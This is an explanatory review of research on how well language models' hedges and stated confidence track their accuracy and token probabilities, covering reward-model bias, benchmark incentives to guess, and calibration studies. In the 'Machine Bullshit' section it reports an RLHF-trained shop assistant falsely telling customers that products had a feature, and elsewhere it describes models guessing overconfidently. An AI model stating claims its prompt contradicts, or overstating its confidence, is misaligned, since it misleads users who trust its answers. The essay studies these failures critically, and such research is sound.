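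Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four more recent ones, including the leader on a standard benchmark. A good reward model should not favor hedging on right answers or penalize it on wrong ones. All five preferred plain wrong answers to the same answers prefixed with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

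Fein and colleagues then removed the direction in the reward models' hidden states that separated hedged answers from plain ones. After that, each model scored plain wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The reward models apparently carried some information about their own mistakes, which a general bias against hedging had masked.

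Developers sometimes write a penalty for hedging into the reward by hand. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, each hedge beyond a quota, such as "possibly" or "seems", multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. Without the penalty, a model could get past a strict judge by hedging everything. But once a caption exceeds its quota, a justified hedge lowers the reward as much as an evasive one.

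### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put much of the blame on how the field grades its models. Six months before Scott Alexander's essay about the exam guesser, they set out the same idea as a calculation. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

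p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

points from answering, and zero from abstaining. Answering is better whenever p is above zero. A model that has adapted to such a test should answer at p = 0.01 just as it does at p = 0.99, and the fact that it answered then tells a reader nothing about p.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

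If a wrong answer carries a penalty of k points, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)k, which is positive only when p exceeds k ÷ (1 + k). To make a model answer only when p exceeds a threshold t, the examiner therefore sets the penalty at t ÷ (1 − t). The table applies this to the Ellery date, with the probability of 0.15 used earlier, and to a date with a probability of 0.80.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if p is above | Expected score at p = 0.15 | Expected score at p = 0.80 |
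|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.40 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −7.50 | −1.00 |

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

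The arithmetic is correct, but it explains guessing better than it explains tone. On a multiple-choice test, a grader that checks only the letter gives "probably B" the same point as "B". Such a test discourages abstaining but not hedging, so the raters' dislike of hedges would have to explain the missing "probably". The argument is also about incentives and isn't an experiment, so it doesn't measure how much of any real model's guessing comes from benchmarks.

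### An index of indifference to truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how far preference training separates a model's claims from its beliefs. Models played a shop assistant, with a prompt that listed three products. The prompt either specified that the cheapest one had the feature a customer wanted, specified that it didn't, or left this out. In one conversation, the customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button, and the prompt didn't specify whether one of the three ovens had it. Before RLHF, the model told the customer that this information was missing. After RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, it stated that all three ovens had the button.

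Across thousands of such scenarios, the model Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present at these rates:

| What the prompt told the model | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures give real likelihood ratios, unlike the invented ones above. Before RLHF, the model was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when it didn't. After RLHF, the ratio was 1.4. Meanwhile, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score rose to over 80%.

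To connect the claims with belief, Liang and colleagues define a Bullshit Index, after Frankfurt's account of bullshit. For each statement, p is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. The claim, y, is 1 if the assistant told the customer that the statement is true and 0 if it told the customer that it is false. Then

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (average p where y = 1 − average p where y = 0) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

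where σ is the standard deviation of p and q is the share of claims with y = 1. An index of 0 means that the claims follow p perfectly or reverse it perfectly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that the two are uncorrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

Suppose a model gives p = 0.9 for five products and 0.1 for five others. If it claims the feature for the first five only, the averages differ by 0.8, σ is 0.4 and q is 0.5, so r is 1 and the index is 0. If training then leads it to claim the feature for every product except one of those at 0.1, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, although p hasn't changed.

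The index is meant to detect that kind of change but doesn't show its cause. The model may have stopped using p, or it may still use p but answer yes at a much lower value. In this case the index would be 0.67 even if the one product the model answered no to were one of those at 0.9, since only the sign of r would change.

It is also doubtful that p is a belief. It is the probability the model gives to a token when forced to choose between two answers, so the index compares one of the model's outputs with another. Liang and colleagues grant that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. When a feature is unspecified, neither answer is right. The judge that classifies the assistant's claims can also label them uncertain, but the formula does not include that category.

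Some of the published figures don't fit the formula either. For GPT-4o-mini the paper gives a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but that correlation would make the index 0.52. All six pairs of figures for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o would fit if the correlations were a tenth of the printed size.

The rates of false claims are better evidence than the index because they don't depend on p. They come from checking the assistant's claims against facts in its prompt, which the model had reported much more faithfully before RLHF. But the models were small and trained to please shoppers, and preference training doesn't always increase false claims. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

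### When the probabilities change too

Liang and colleagues interpret their results as showing that RLHF makes models less committed to reporting the truth, more than it confuses them about what is true. On that view, the model's uncertainty remains after RLHF and only its wording changes. This may be right, but comparing outputs before and after training can't establish it, because training also changes the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that these probabilities were close to the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning and further from it afterwards.

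The one-or-nothing grading rule gives a reason to expect this. In the earlier example, five of the ten replies about Ellery gave 1867, three gave 1871 and two gave 1869. Suppose the model is calibrated, so that on questions like this its first choice is right 50% of the time, its second 30% and its third 20%. Sampling in those proportions earns an average of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 points per question, while always giving the first choice earns 0.5. Training for the higher score therefore pushes the probability of "1867" from 0.5 towards 1, and the semantic entropy from 1.03 towards 0, even though the model has learned nothing new about Ellery.

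After such training, a high token probability might reflect knowledge or only a habit of committing to the best guess. If a model's tone and token probabilities both become more confident, they may agree more closely without either becoming a better guide to the facts. If only the tone becomes more confident, the model may still have lost some of its internal signal of error without its token probabilities showing the loss. Adding more models doesn't solve this problem, even in a comparison of 30 base and instruction-tuned models. The same problem makes it harder to judge training for honest confidence from outputs alone. Researchers need a measure of doubt that the training didn't directly reward. Hidden states are the obvious place to look, although training changes those too.

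## Confident words compared with correct answers

The simplest way to test a model's confidence is to ask it a set of questions, record each answer and how sure it sounds, and check the answers against a key. Researchers don't need access to probabilities or hidden states, so they can test closed commercial models and even people in the same way.

### Stated confidence in older chatbots

Two papers from 2023 reached different conclusions about whether models could accurately express their confidence as a number. Tian and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that models tuned with human feedback could be well calibrated when asked. Xiong and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models overstated their certainty across many tasks. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, discuss both papers and point out that the results depended heavily on how researchers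 worded the request. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) also attributes some of the disagreement to differences in method. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models were much less overconfident when researchers asked for a confidence score first and for the answer separately.

On medical questions, models stated nearly the same average confidence whether they were right or wrong. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* compared twelve models, whose stated confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The widest gap for any model was 5.9 percentage points, and four models were slightly more confident when wrong. GPT-4o was underconfident, with 73.8% of its answers correct but an average stated confidence of 63%. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language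 Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the typical stated confidence ranged from 90% for one model to 100% for another, and the models gave their confidence in multiples of five.

*Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of four systems on China's nursing licence exam, gives enough detail to calculate likelihood ratios. It counts a confidence score of 8 or more as high.

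| System | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right, before and after seeing high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 146 of 151 | 76 of 86 | 1.09 | 63.7% → 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 165 of 166 | 67 of 71 | 1.05 | 70.0% → 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 204 of 205 | 30 of 32 | 1.06 | 86.5% → 87.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 199 of 202 | 33 of 35 | 1.04 | 85.2% → 85.8% |

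These ratios are close to the 1.08 in the invented example of the 1,000 questions. Confidence and accuracy had a statistically significant link in three of the four systems. The link is probably not due to chance, but a nurse who relied on it would barely have changed their mind about any answer. Low confidence was more useful. Four of GPT-4o's five answers below the cut-off were wrong, though five answers are too few to support a firm conclusion. The cut-off also treats an 8 and a 10 alike, so the full scores may have separated right answers from wrong ones better.

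### Estimates before and after a task

Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to rate their confidence in each answer and to estimate their total score. In the first two of their five studies, participants predicted football results and Oscar winners. Gemini's average estimate and average score were both 6.13 out of nine Oscar categories. Bard, Gemini's predecessor, estimated that it would get 65.7% of the football games right but got 56.7%.

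The other three studies asked participants to estimate their total score twice, after a short practice round and at the end. In one study, participants identified 20 rough sketches. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions of the "more or fewer than 75?" kind. In the third, they answered 30 similar questions about an unnamed university, based on data that nobody could look up. The table shows average scores and estimates, and the AUROC for the confidence ratings on individual answers.

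| Task and participant | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 sketches:** people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| **22 trivia questions:** people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
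| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| **30 university questions:** people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

Haiku's estimates improved afterwards in both studies that included it, and Sonnet's improved on the trivia, although Bittel wrote in the university's publicity that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. People's trivia estimates didn't improve, because they went from about right to too low. Across 24 comparisons of calibration, the chatbots did better than people in 13, worse in seven and equally well in four.

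A model can badly misjudge its total score and still have some idea which answers are doubtful, or estimate the total well with no such idea. Gemini's sketch results most resemble a complete lack of self-awareness, since it recognised on average fewer than one of the twenty sketches in a game and then estimated that it had recognised fourteen. But its ratings for single sketches still tended to be higher for the ones it got right, with an AUROC not significantly different from people's. That AUROC is imprecise because Gemini made only about 28 right guesses in 30 games. On the trivia, Haiku's final estimate was only half a question too high, but its ratings for single questions were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

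Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of doing the task, such as noticing that they are struggling to remember something, and that chatbots have no such experience. That would explain why ChatGPT and Gemini failed to improve, but not Haiku's results. The studies also didn't test this explanation directly. A chatbot that raises its estimate after doing badly may have no internal trace of its mistakes, or it may have one that doesn't affect the estimate it gives.

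### What reasoning models add

These chatbots all answered more or less directly. Reasoning models first write out a long chain of working, in which they may check a step or start again, and developers hoped this would also make their confidence more accurate. Zeng and colleagues compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models from the same families. The open models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind today's best, but they allow a comparison of different kinds of training on the same base model.

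On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 solved 23% with an ECE of 0.570, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 68% with an ECE of 0.136. If both were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average stated confidence was about 80% and 82% respectively. So R1 was much better calibrated mostly because its accuracy rose while its confidence hardly changed. The AUROC also rose, from 0.80 to 0.94, which is harder to explain by higher accuracy alone, because it means that R1's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

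The gains were smaller or absent on short factual questions, where working through the problem helps less. On the SimpleQA test, the AUROC rose from 0.695 for V3 to 0.705 for R1. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, it stayed at about 0.61 regardless of training.

The Qwen reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. On SimpleQA and a second factual test, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined 2,492 questions, while a reasoning model trained from the same base on examples of worked reasoning declined 76. The reasoning model was right 17.5% of the time on questions both models answered, but only 3.7% of the time on those it attempted and the ordinary model declined. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on these questions was 0.717, which puts its average stated confidence at about 75%.

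*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) is more favourable to reasoning models. It found them better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 settings, including on tests of knowledge where the two kinds were about equally accurate. The paper attributes this to the reasoning process, during which models revise their confidence. Consistent with that explanation, Zeng and colleagues found that longer chains of reasoning on science questions went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. They also cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and declined more of them. The Qwen models' tendency not to decline questions therefore probably came from how their developers trained them, not from reasoning itself.

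### Frontier models in late 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in dozens of subjects. Scale, the company behind its leaderboard, asks each model for an answer and a confidence figure. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a calibration error that differs slightly from the ECE. It is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count more. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have an error roughly equal to its percentage of wrong answers, which the last column of the table gives for comparison. All the models in the table were on the leaderboard by May 2026.

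| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was barely better calibrated than a claim of certainty on every question. By December 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard scored 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. The second-place model's accuracy was 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its calibration error was only 20. Since models with similar accuracy can differ this much in calibration, higher accuracy doesn't by itself produce well-calibrated confidence.

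The exam probably makes models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use. Its organisers considered a question only if several leading models of the time had failed to answer it correctly, which excluded many questions that models answered confidently and correctly. Any errors in the answer key would add to the effect, because some confident, correct answers would be marked wrong. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research group FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partly replicated this finding. The Center for AI Safety, which created the exam with Scale, released a revised version in September 2026.

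Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures whether models decline to answer when they should. It tests factual recall, counts right answers for a model and wrong ones against it, and has no penalty for declining. It also reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In other words, it takes all the questions a model didn't get right and asks what share it got wrong.

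In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% of questions wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, would then be about 57%, although rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rate, 4%, so they almost always declined or partly answered when they didn't have the right answer.

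Claude Fable 5.2 may still have been able to tell what it didn't know. As with the one-point penalty in the earlier table, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would answer every question on which it had a 60% chance, and would get many of them wrong. A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model could achieve one by declining nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

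Still, when a current model answers at all, that is some evidence that the answer is correct. About 87% of the questions that Claude Fable 5.2 attempted were right. A model with Gemini 4's hallucination rate that knew only half the answers would be right on at least 96% of the questions it attempted. Models have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched, and the leader scored 13. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis put the lowest hallucination rate at 17%. The organisation changed the questions in October, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it removed the ones that had become too easy.

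### Whether "fairly certain" has a stable meaning

Most people never ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they have to judge its confidence by its phrasing. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether phrases like "fairly certain" could convey confidence as numbers do. The paper argues that a model doesn't have to use these phrases the way people do. If answers marked "fairly certain" were consistently right about 65% of the time, users could learn what the phrase meant.

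They define the "marker confidence" of a phrase as the accuracy of the answers that contain it:

marker confidence = right answers containing the phrase ÷ all answers containing the phrase

GPT-4o, for example, used "fairly certain" 31 times on a set of yes-or-no questions and was right 20 times, so the phrase had a marker confidence of 64.5%. Liu and colleagues calculated marker confidence for every phrase that seven models used on seven sets of questions, on topics including common sense, law and medicine. They used these figures to predict accuracy on new questions.

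When the new questions came from the same set, the average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points. When they came from a different set, it rose to 17.7, slightly worse than the 16.6 when the models stated their confidence as numbers. The researchers conclude that confidence phrases are fairly reliable within one kind of question but not across kinds.

The result within one set is weaker than it looks, because phrases, like numbers, can be well calibrated without being informative. A model that is right 70% of the time whether it writes "probably" or "certainly" would do very well on this test, even though its choice of word doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

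Answers containing a given phrase tended to be more accurate on question sets where the model was more accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.76. If "fairly certain" had a stable meaning, a model would use it less often on harder questions, and the answers containing it would stay about as accurate as before. Instead, the models seem to have kept using the same phrases even as they got more answers wrong. The order of the phrases from most to least accurate also changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order on every set.

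One criticism by Liu and colleagues seems unfair. They expected some phrases to signal near-certain error, and they fault the models because only four of the 49 combinations of model and question set included a phrase with an accuracy below 10%. But three of the seven sets consisted of yes-or-no questions, where a blind guess is right half the time. On those questions, a model that was right less than 10% of the time when it wrote "unlikely" could be right more than 90% of the time by giving the opposite answer.

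The more accurate models used confidence phrases more consistently. Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o had the lowest errors across sets, at 10.4 and 11.8 percentage points. All seven models date from 2024, so current ones may be even more consistent. The prompts required each answer to contain a phrase expressing confidence, so the study provides much less evidence about plain statements without such phrases, which make up most of a chatbot's confident tone.

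### What readers take from it

A confident tone can mislead readers because they don't seem to discount it appropriately. According to UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, people generally overestimate the accuracy of models' answers, and wording that expresses uncertainty can help them judge better. Cash and colleagues report more specifically that people had more confidence in the answers than the models' token probabilities warranted. They also cite work by Colombatto and Fleming in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a person who gave the same response.

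In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested explicit signals of confidence on a much larger group of 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers contained a specific error, such as a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg in the medical answer. Some screenshots also expressed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

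People rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. Answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence signal 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The researchers assigned the signals regardless of accuracy, so the signals influenced people about as much as whether the answer was true. Both effects were small, and even answers with a low-confidence signal scored well above the middle of the scale.

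Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer affected trust. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points among people who learned the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 among those who learned it was right. Trust also fell more on average after high-confidence signals than after low-confidence ones. Outside an experiment, though, readers often don't find out that an answer was wrong.

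People also disagreed about what the signals meant. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer and no further checking was needed, so even a perfectly calibrated 85% would have misled that person.

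### What an answer key can't settle

When a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as DeepSeek-R1's did on the mathematics problems, the model must have had some information that differed between them when it wrote the number. That information may have been only a general indication of which problems are hard. If a model's stated confidence doesn't separate them, the model may still have such information. For example, a model that writes "90%" after every answer gets the same scores whether or not its hidden states distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and testing it on more questions wouldn't reveal which is true.

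The two Qwen models, built from the same base, show the problem with real data. One declined thousands of factual questions, and the other answered most of them wrongly at about 75% confidence. The second model's training may have removed whatever the first used to recognise those questions, or left it in place but stopped it from affecting what the model says. The answers and confidence figures could have been the same in both cases.

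## Confident words compared with the model's other outputs

Other studies compare the confidence a model expresses in words with its other outputs, such as its token probabilities, its answers on repeated runs, its choices, and the reasoning it writes before answering. This comparison doesn't require an answer key. In the Ellery example, a stated confidence of 95% conflicts with a token probability of 0.15 whether or not 1867 is right.

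### Stated confidence and token probabilities

In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of models' stated certainty with the probabilities they gave their answers. They recorded the probability of the option a model chose on a multiple-choice question, then showed the model its answer and asked how certain it was, on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". They measured how closely the two rankings of the answers agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A GPT-3 model trained without human feedback scored about zero on all five question sets. A later version trained with human feedback scored between 0.25 and 0.40, and GPT-4 averaged 0.42.

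Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger study of 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. In eight tasks, the model chose from fixed options and scored its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the score with the probability of the chosen option. In the other two, the model answered freely, and the researchers compared the score with the semantic entropy of five sampled replies.

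The comparison uses three measures for the fixed-option tasks because two confidence figures can agree on one measure and disagree on another. Correlation measures whether the figures rise and fall together, distance measures how close they are, and expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with accuracy. If a model gives a confidence score of 10 when its probability is 0.9, 9 when it is 0.8, and 8 when it is 0.7, the correlation is perfect even though every score is too high. If it always gives 9 while its probabilities vary between 0.85 and 0.95, the distance is small but there is no correlation.

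Across individual answers, the average correlation was 0.135, so either figure accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. When the researchers averaged both figures for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. But instruction-tuned models tended to have higher averages than base models on both figures, and that alone produces a correlation when the two groups are pooled. The table shows the two groups separately.

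| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between averages | 0.26 | −0.005 |
| Average correlation across individual answers | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated confidence and probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Instruction tuning seems to have cut the link between words and probabilities in the top row, but not in the second. The second row covers individual answers, which are what a user cares about, and there the tuned models' correlation was slightly higher, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Tuned models also did better on free-answer trivia, where ten of them had correlations with semantic entropy between 0.15 and 0.59, compared with −0.03 to 0.36 for their base versions. But tuning clearly worsened the level of the scores, which were further from both the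 probabilities and the truth.

The wording of the prompt could change the models' confidence scores without making them more informative. Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the questions for three models. The remarks were praise ("You are a genius"), insults, or nonsense, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. All three kinds raised the average score, from 8.43 to 8.81 after praise and to 8.61 after insults. But the correlation between the scores and the models' probabilities fell from 0.27 to 0.13 after praise and to 0.15 after insults. Telling the models to report a confidence that reflected their own probabilities did not significantly change the average score or the correlation.

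### Scores that bunch near the top

A low correlation can mean that a model's words are unrelated to its probabilities, or that the model uses too few different scores for a relationship to show.

If ten answers have probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and the model scores them 1, 2 and so on up to 10, the correlation is 1. If it gives every answer a 9, the correlation is undefined because the scores don't vary. If it gives the least probable answer an 8 and the other nine a 9, the correlation is just 0.52, even though the only distinction it made is correct. If the 8 goes to the answer with a probability of 50% instead, the correlation drops to 0.06. When scores are this bunched, the correlation depends almost entirely on which answers get the one or two unusual scores.

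In tests by Zhang and colleagues, smaller base models often gave a confidence score of 8 or 10 whatever the question. Larger base models varied their scores more, and their scores correlated more strongly with their probabilities. In larger instruction-tuned models, the probabilities were bunched near 1, which left little variation for the scores to follow. Newer models weren't always better. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 in the base models with 14 billion parameters, and the average correlation for the Qwen family fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

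The researchers therefore describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from a model's internal confidence to its text. Models use only a few of the available scores, so different levels of internal confidence can get the same score. Using more of the scale helps rank answers but doesn't make the scores accurate. In the researchers' regressions, models with more varied scores had higher correlations, but their scores were also further from the probabilities.

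Stated confidence can be useful even if it loses some information. In a small test, GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, and the final answer was chosen by vote. Counting every vote equally gave 73.1% accuracy. Weighting the votes by three levels of stated confidence gave 75.3%, and weighting them by a score from 0 to 10 gave 78.3%.

The channel metaphor assumes that a model's confidence score transmits information about its probabilities. But the model might work out the score separately, from how hard the question looks. The score would still correlate weakly with the probabilities because hard questions lower both. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis is diagnostic and not causal, so it can't distinguish these two explanations.

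### Why probabilities are only a proxy

When a model's words and probabilities disagree, the error is not always in the words. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model was asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?" It chose "school" from the options with a probability of 0.99, but then rated its certainty at only 0.2 out of 1. The probability reflects how much better "school" fits than the other options. The low rating is arguably more sensible, since the question has no single true answer.

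The probability a model gives an answer also depends on when researchers measure it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering questions about images. As the reasoning went on, the probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. Once a model has written several sentences that point to one answer, that answer is easy to predict from the text, so its probability depends more on which answer the reasoning favors than on how good the reasoning is.

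In a small study of two image models with about two billion parameters each, token probabilities were useful for detecting errors but could fail suddenly. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked the models to identify dishes in photographs, some of them darkened, blurred or otherwise degraded. One model, Qwen2-VL, stated an average confidence between 87% and 90% under every condition. In photographs with strong glare, it got 13 of 100 wrong. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.91 for its token probabilities.

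Some of the study's most striking results are weaker than they look. On undamaged photographs, the AUROC was 0.92 for token probabilities and 0.49 for stated confidence, but the model was 99% accurate, so each figure depends on a single wrong answer. On very dark photographs, accuracy fell to 22%, so there were plenty of errors. Stated confidence was still 87% and the token probabilities had barely fallen. The AUROC for token probabilities was 0.62, which isn't reliably better than chance. If the token probabilities are the model's real opinion, then that opinion was badly wrong for most of the dark photographs.

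### Hedges and repeated answers

Most chatbot answers contain no confidence score, so it matters whether a model's ordinary hedges follow its other outputs too. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed that a model should hedge a claim to the degree that its own repeated answers contradict it. They asked each question another 20 times and defined the model's confidence in its original claim as the share of these answers that didn't contradict it. They also gave each claim a "decisiveness", which is the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone. For an answer that makes several claims,

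faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − confidence|

In the earlier example, half of the ten replies about Ellery gave 1867, so the model's confidence in that year is 0.5. A flat "She was born in 1867" has a decisiveness of about 1 and a faithfulness of 0.5. "It may have been 1867, but I'm not sure" has a decisiveness nearer 0.5, so its faithfulness is close to 1. Neither calculation uses her actual birth year.

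To compare models fairly, the researchers averaged faithfulness evenly over the whole range of confidence. A model that states everything flatly scores 0.5 on this average, because the gap between its wording and its confidence grows from 0 when its confidence is 1 to 1 when its confidence is 0. Five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions, and they used no hedges even where their repeated answers varied widely. When the prompt told them to hedge if uncertain, the best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets. But the models often hedged claims they repeated consistently and flatly stated claims they kept changing.

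The problem persists in newer models. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe even strong models' replies as typically unhedged, or hedged in ways that don't reflect how much the answers vary.

The measure of decisiveness depends on how people understand hedges, but a model might use them differently. It could write "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly", and a reader who learned this could still interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. For each epistemic marker, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing it, again measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers. The earlier study of phrases like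 "fairly certain" used the accuracy of the answers instead.

Predicting the model's confidence in new sentences from each marker's average gave average errors of 0.08 to 0.16 within one set of questions and 0.12 to 0.29 across sets. The markers also had similar averages. In two Gemini 3 models, the standard deviation across markers was only about 8% of the mean, so a reader could learn little about the model's confidence from its choice of marker.

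The order of the markers seemed more stable, with a rank correlation between question sets of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. For most models, though, much of this apparent order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, because Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as one of the markers. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, while a much smaller Qwen model was unaffected. The choice between "probably" and "I think" carried much less information than whether the model hedged at all.

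That difference could be useful to readers, who can see whether a sentence has a hedge. But Liu and Cohan prompted the models to use a marker when uncertain. Without such an instruction, the models that Yona and colleagues tested never hedged, so their answers lacked the most informative distinction.

### Choices that contradict stated confidence

People's choices are often better evidence of what they believe than their words. Someone who says a horse is certain to win but won't bet on it probably has doubts. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) looked for similar contradictions in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

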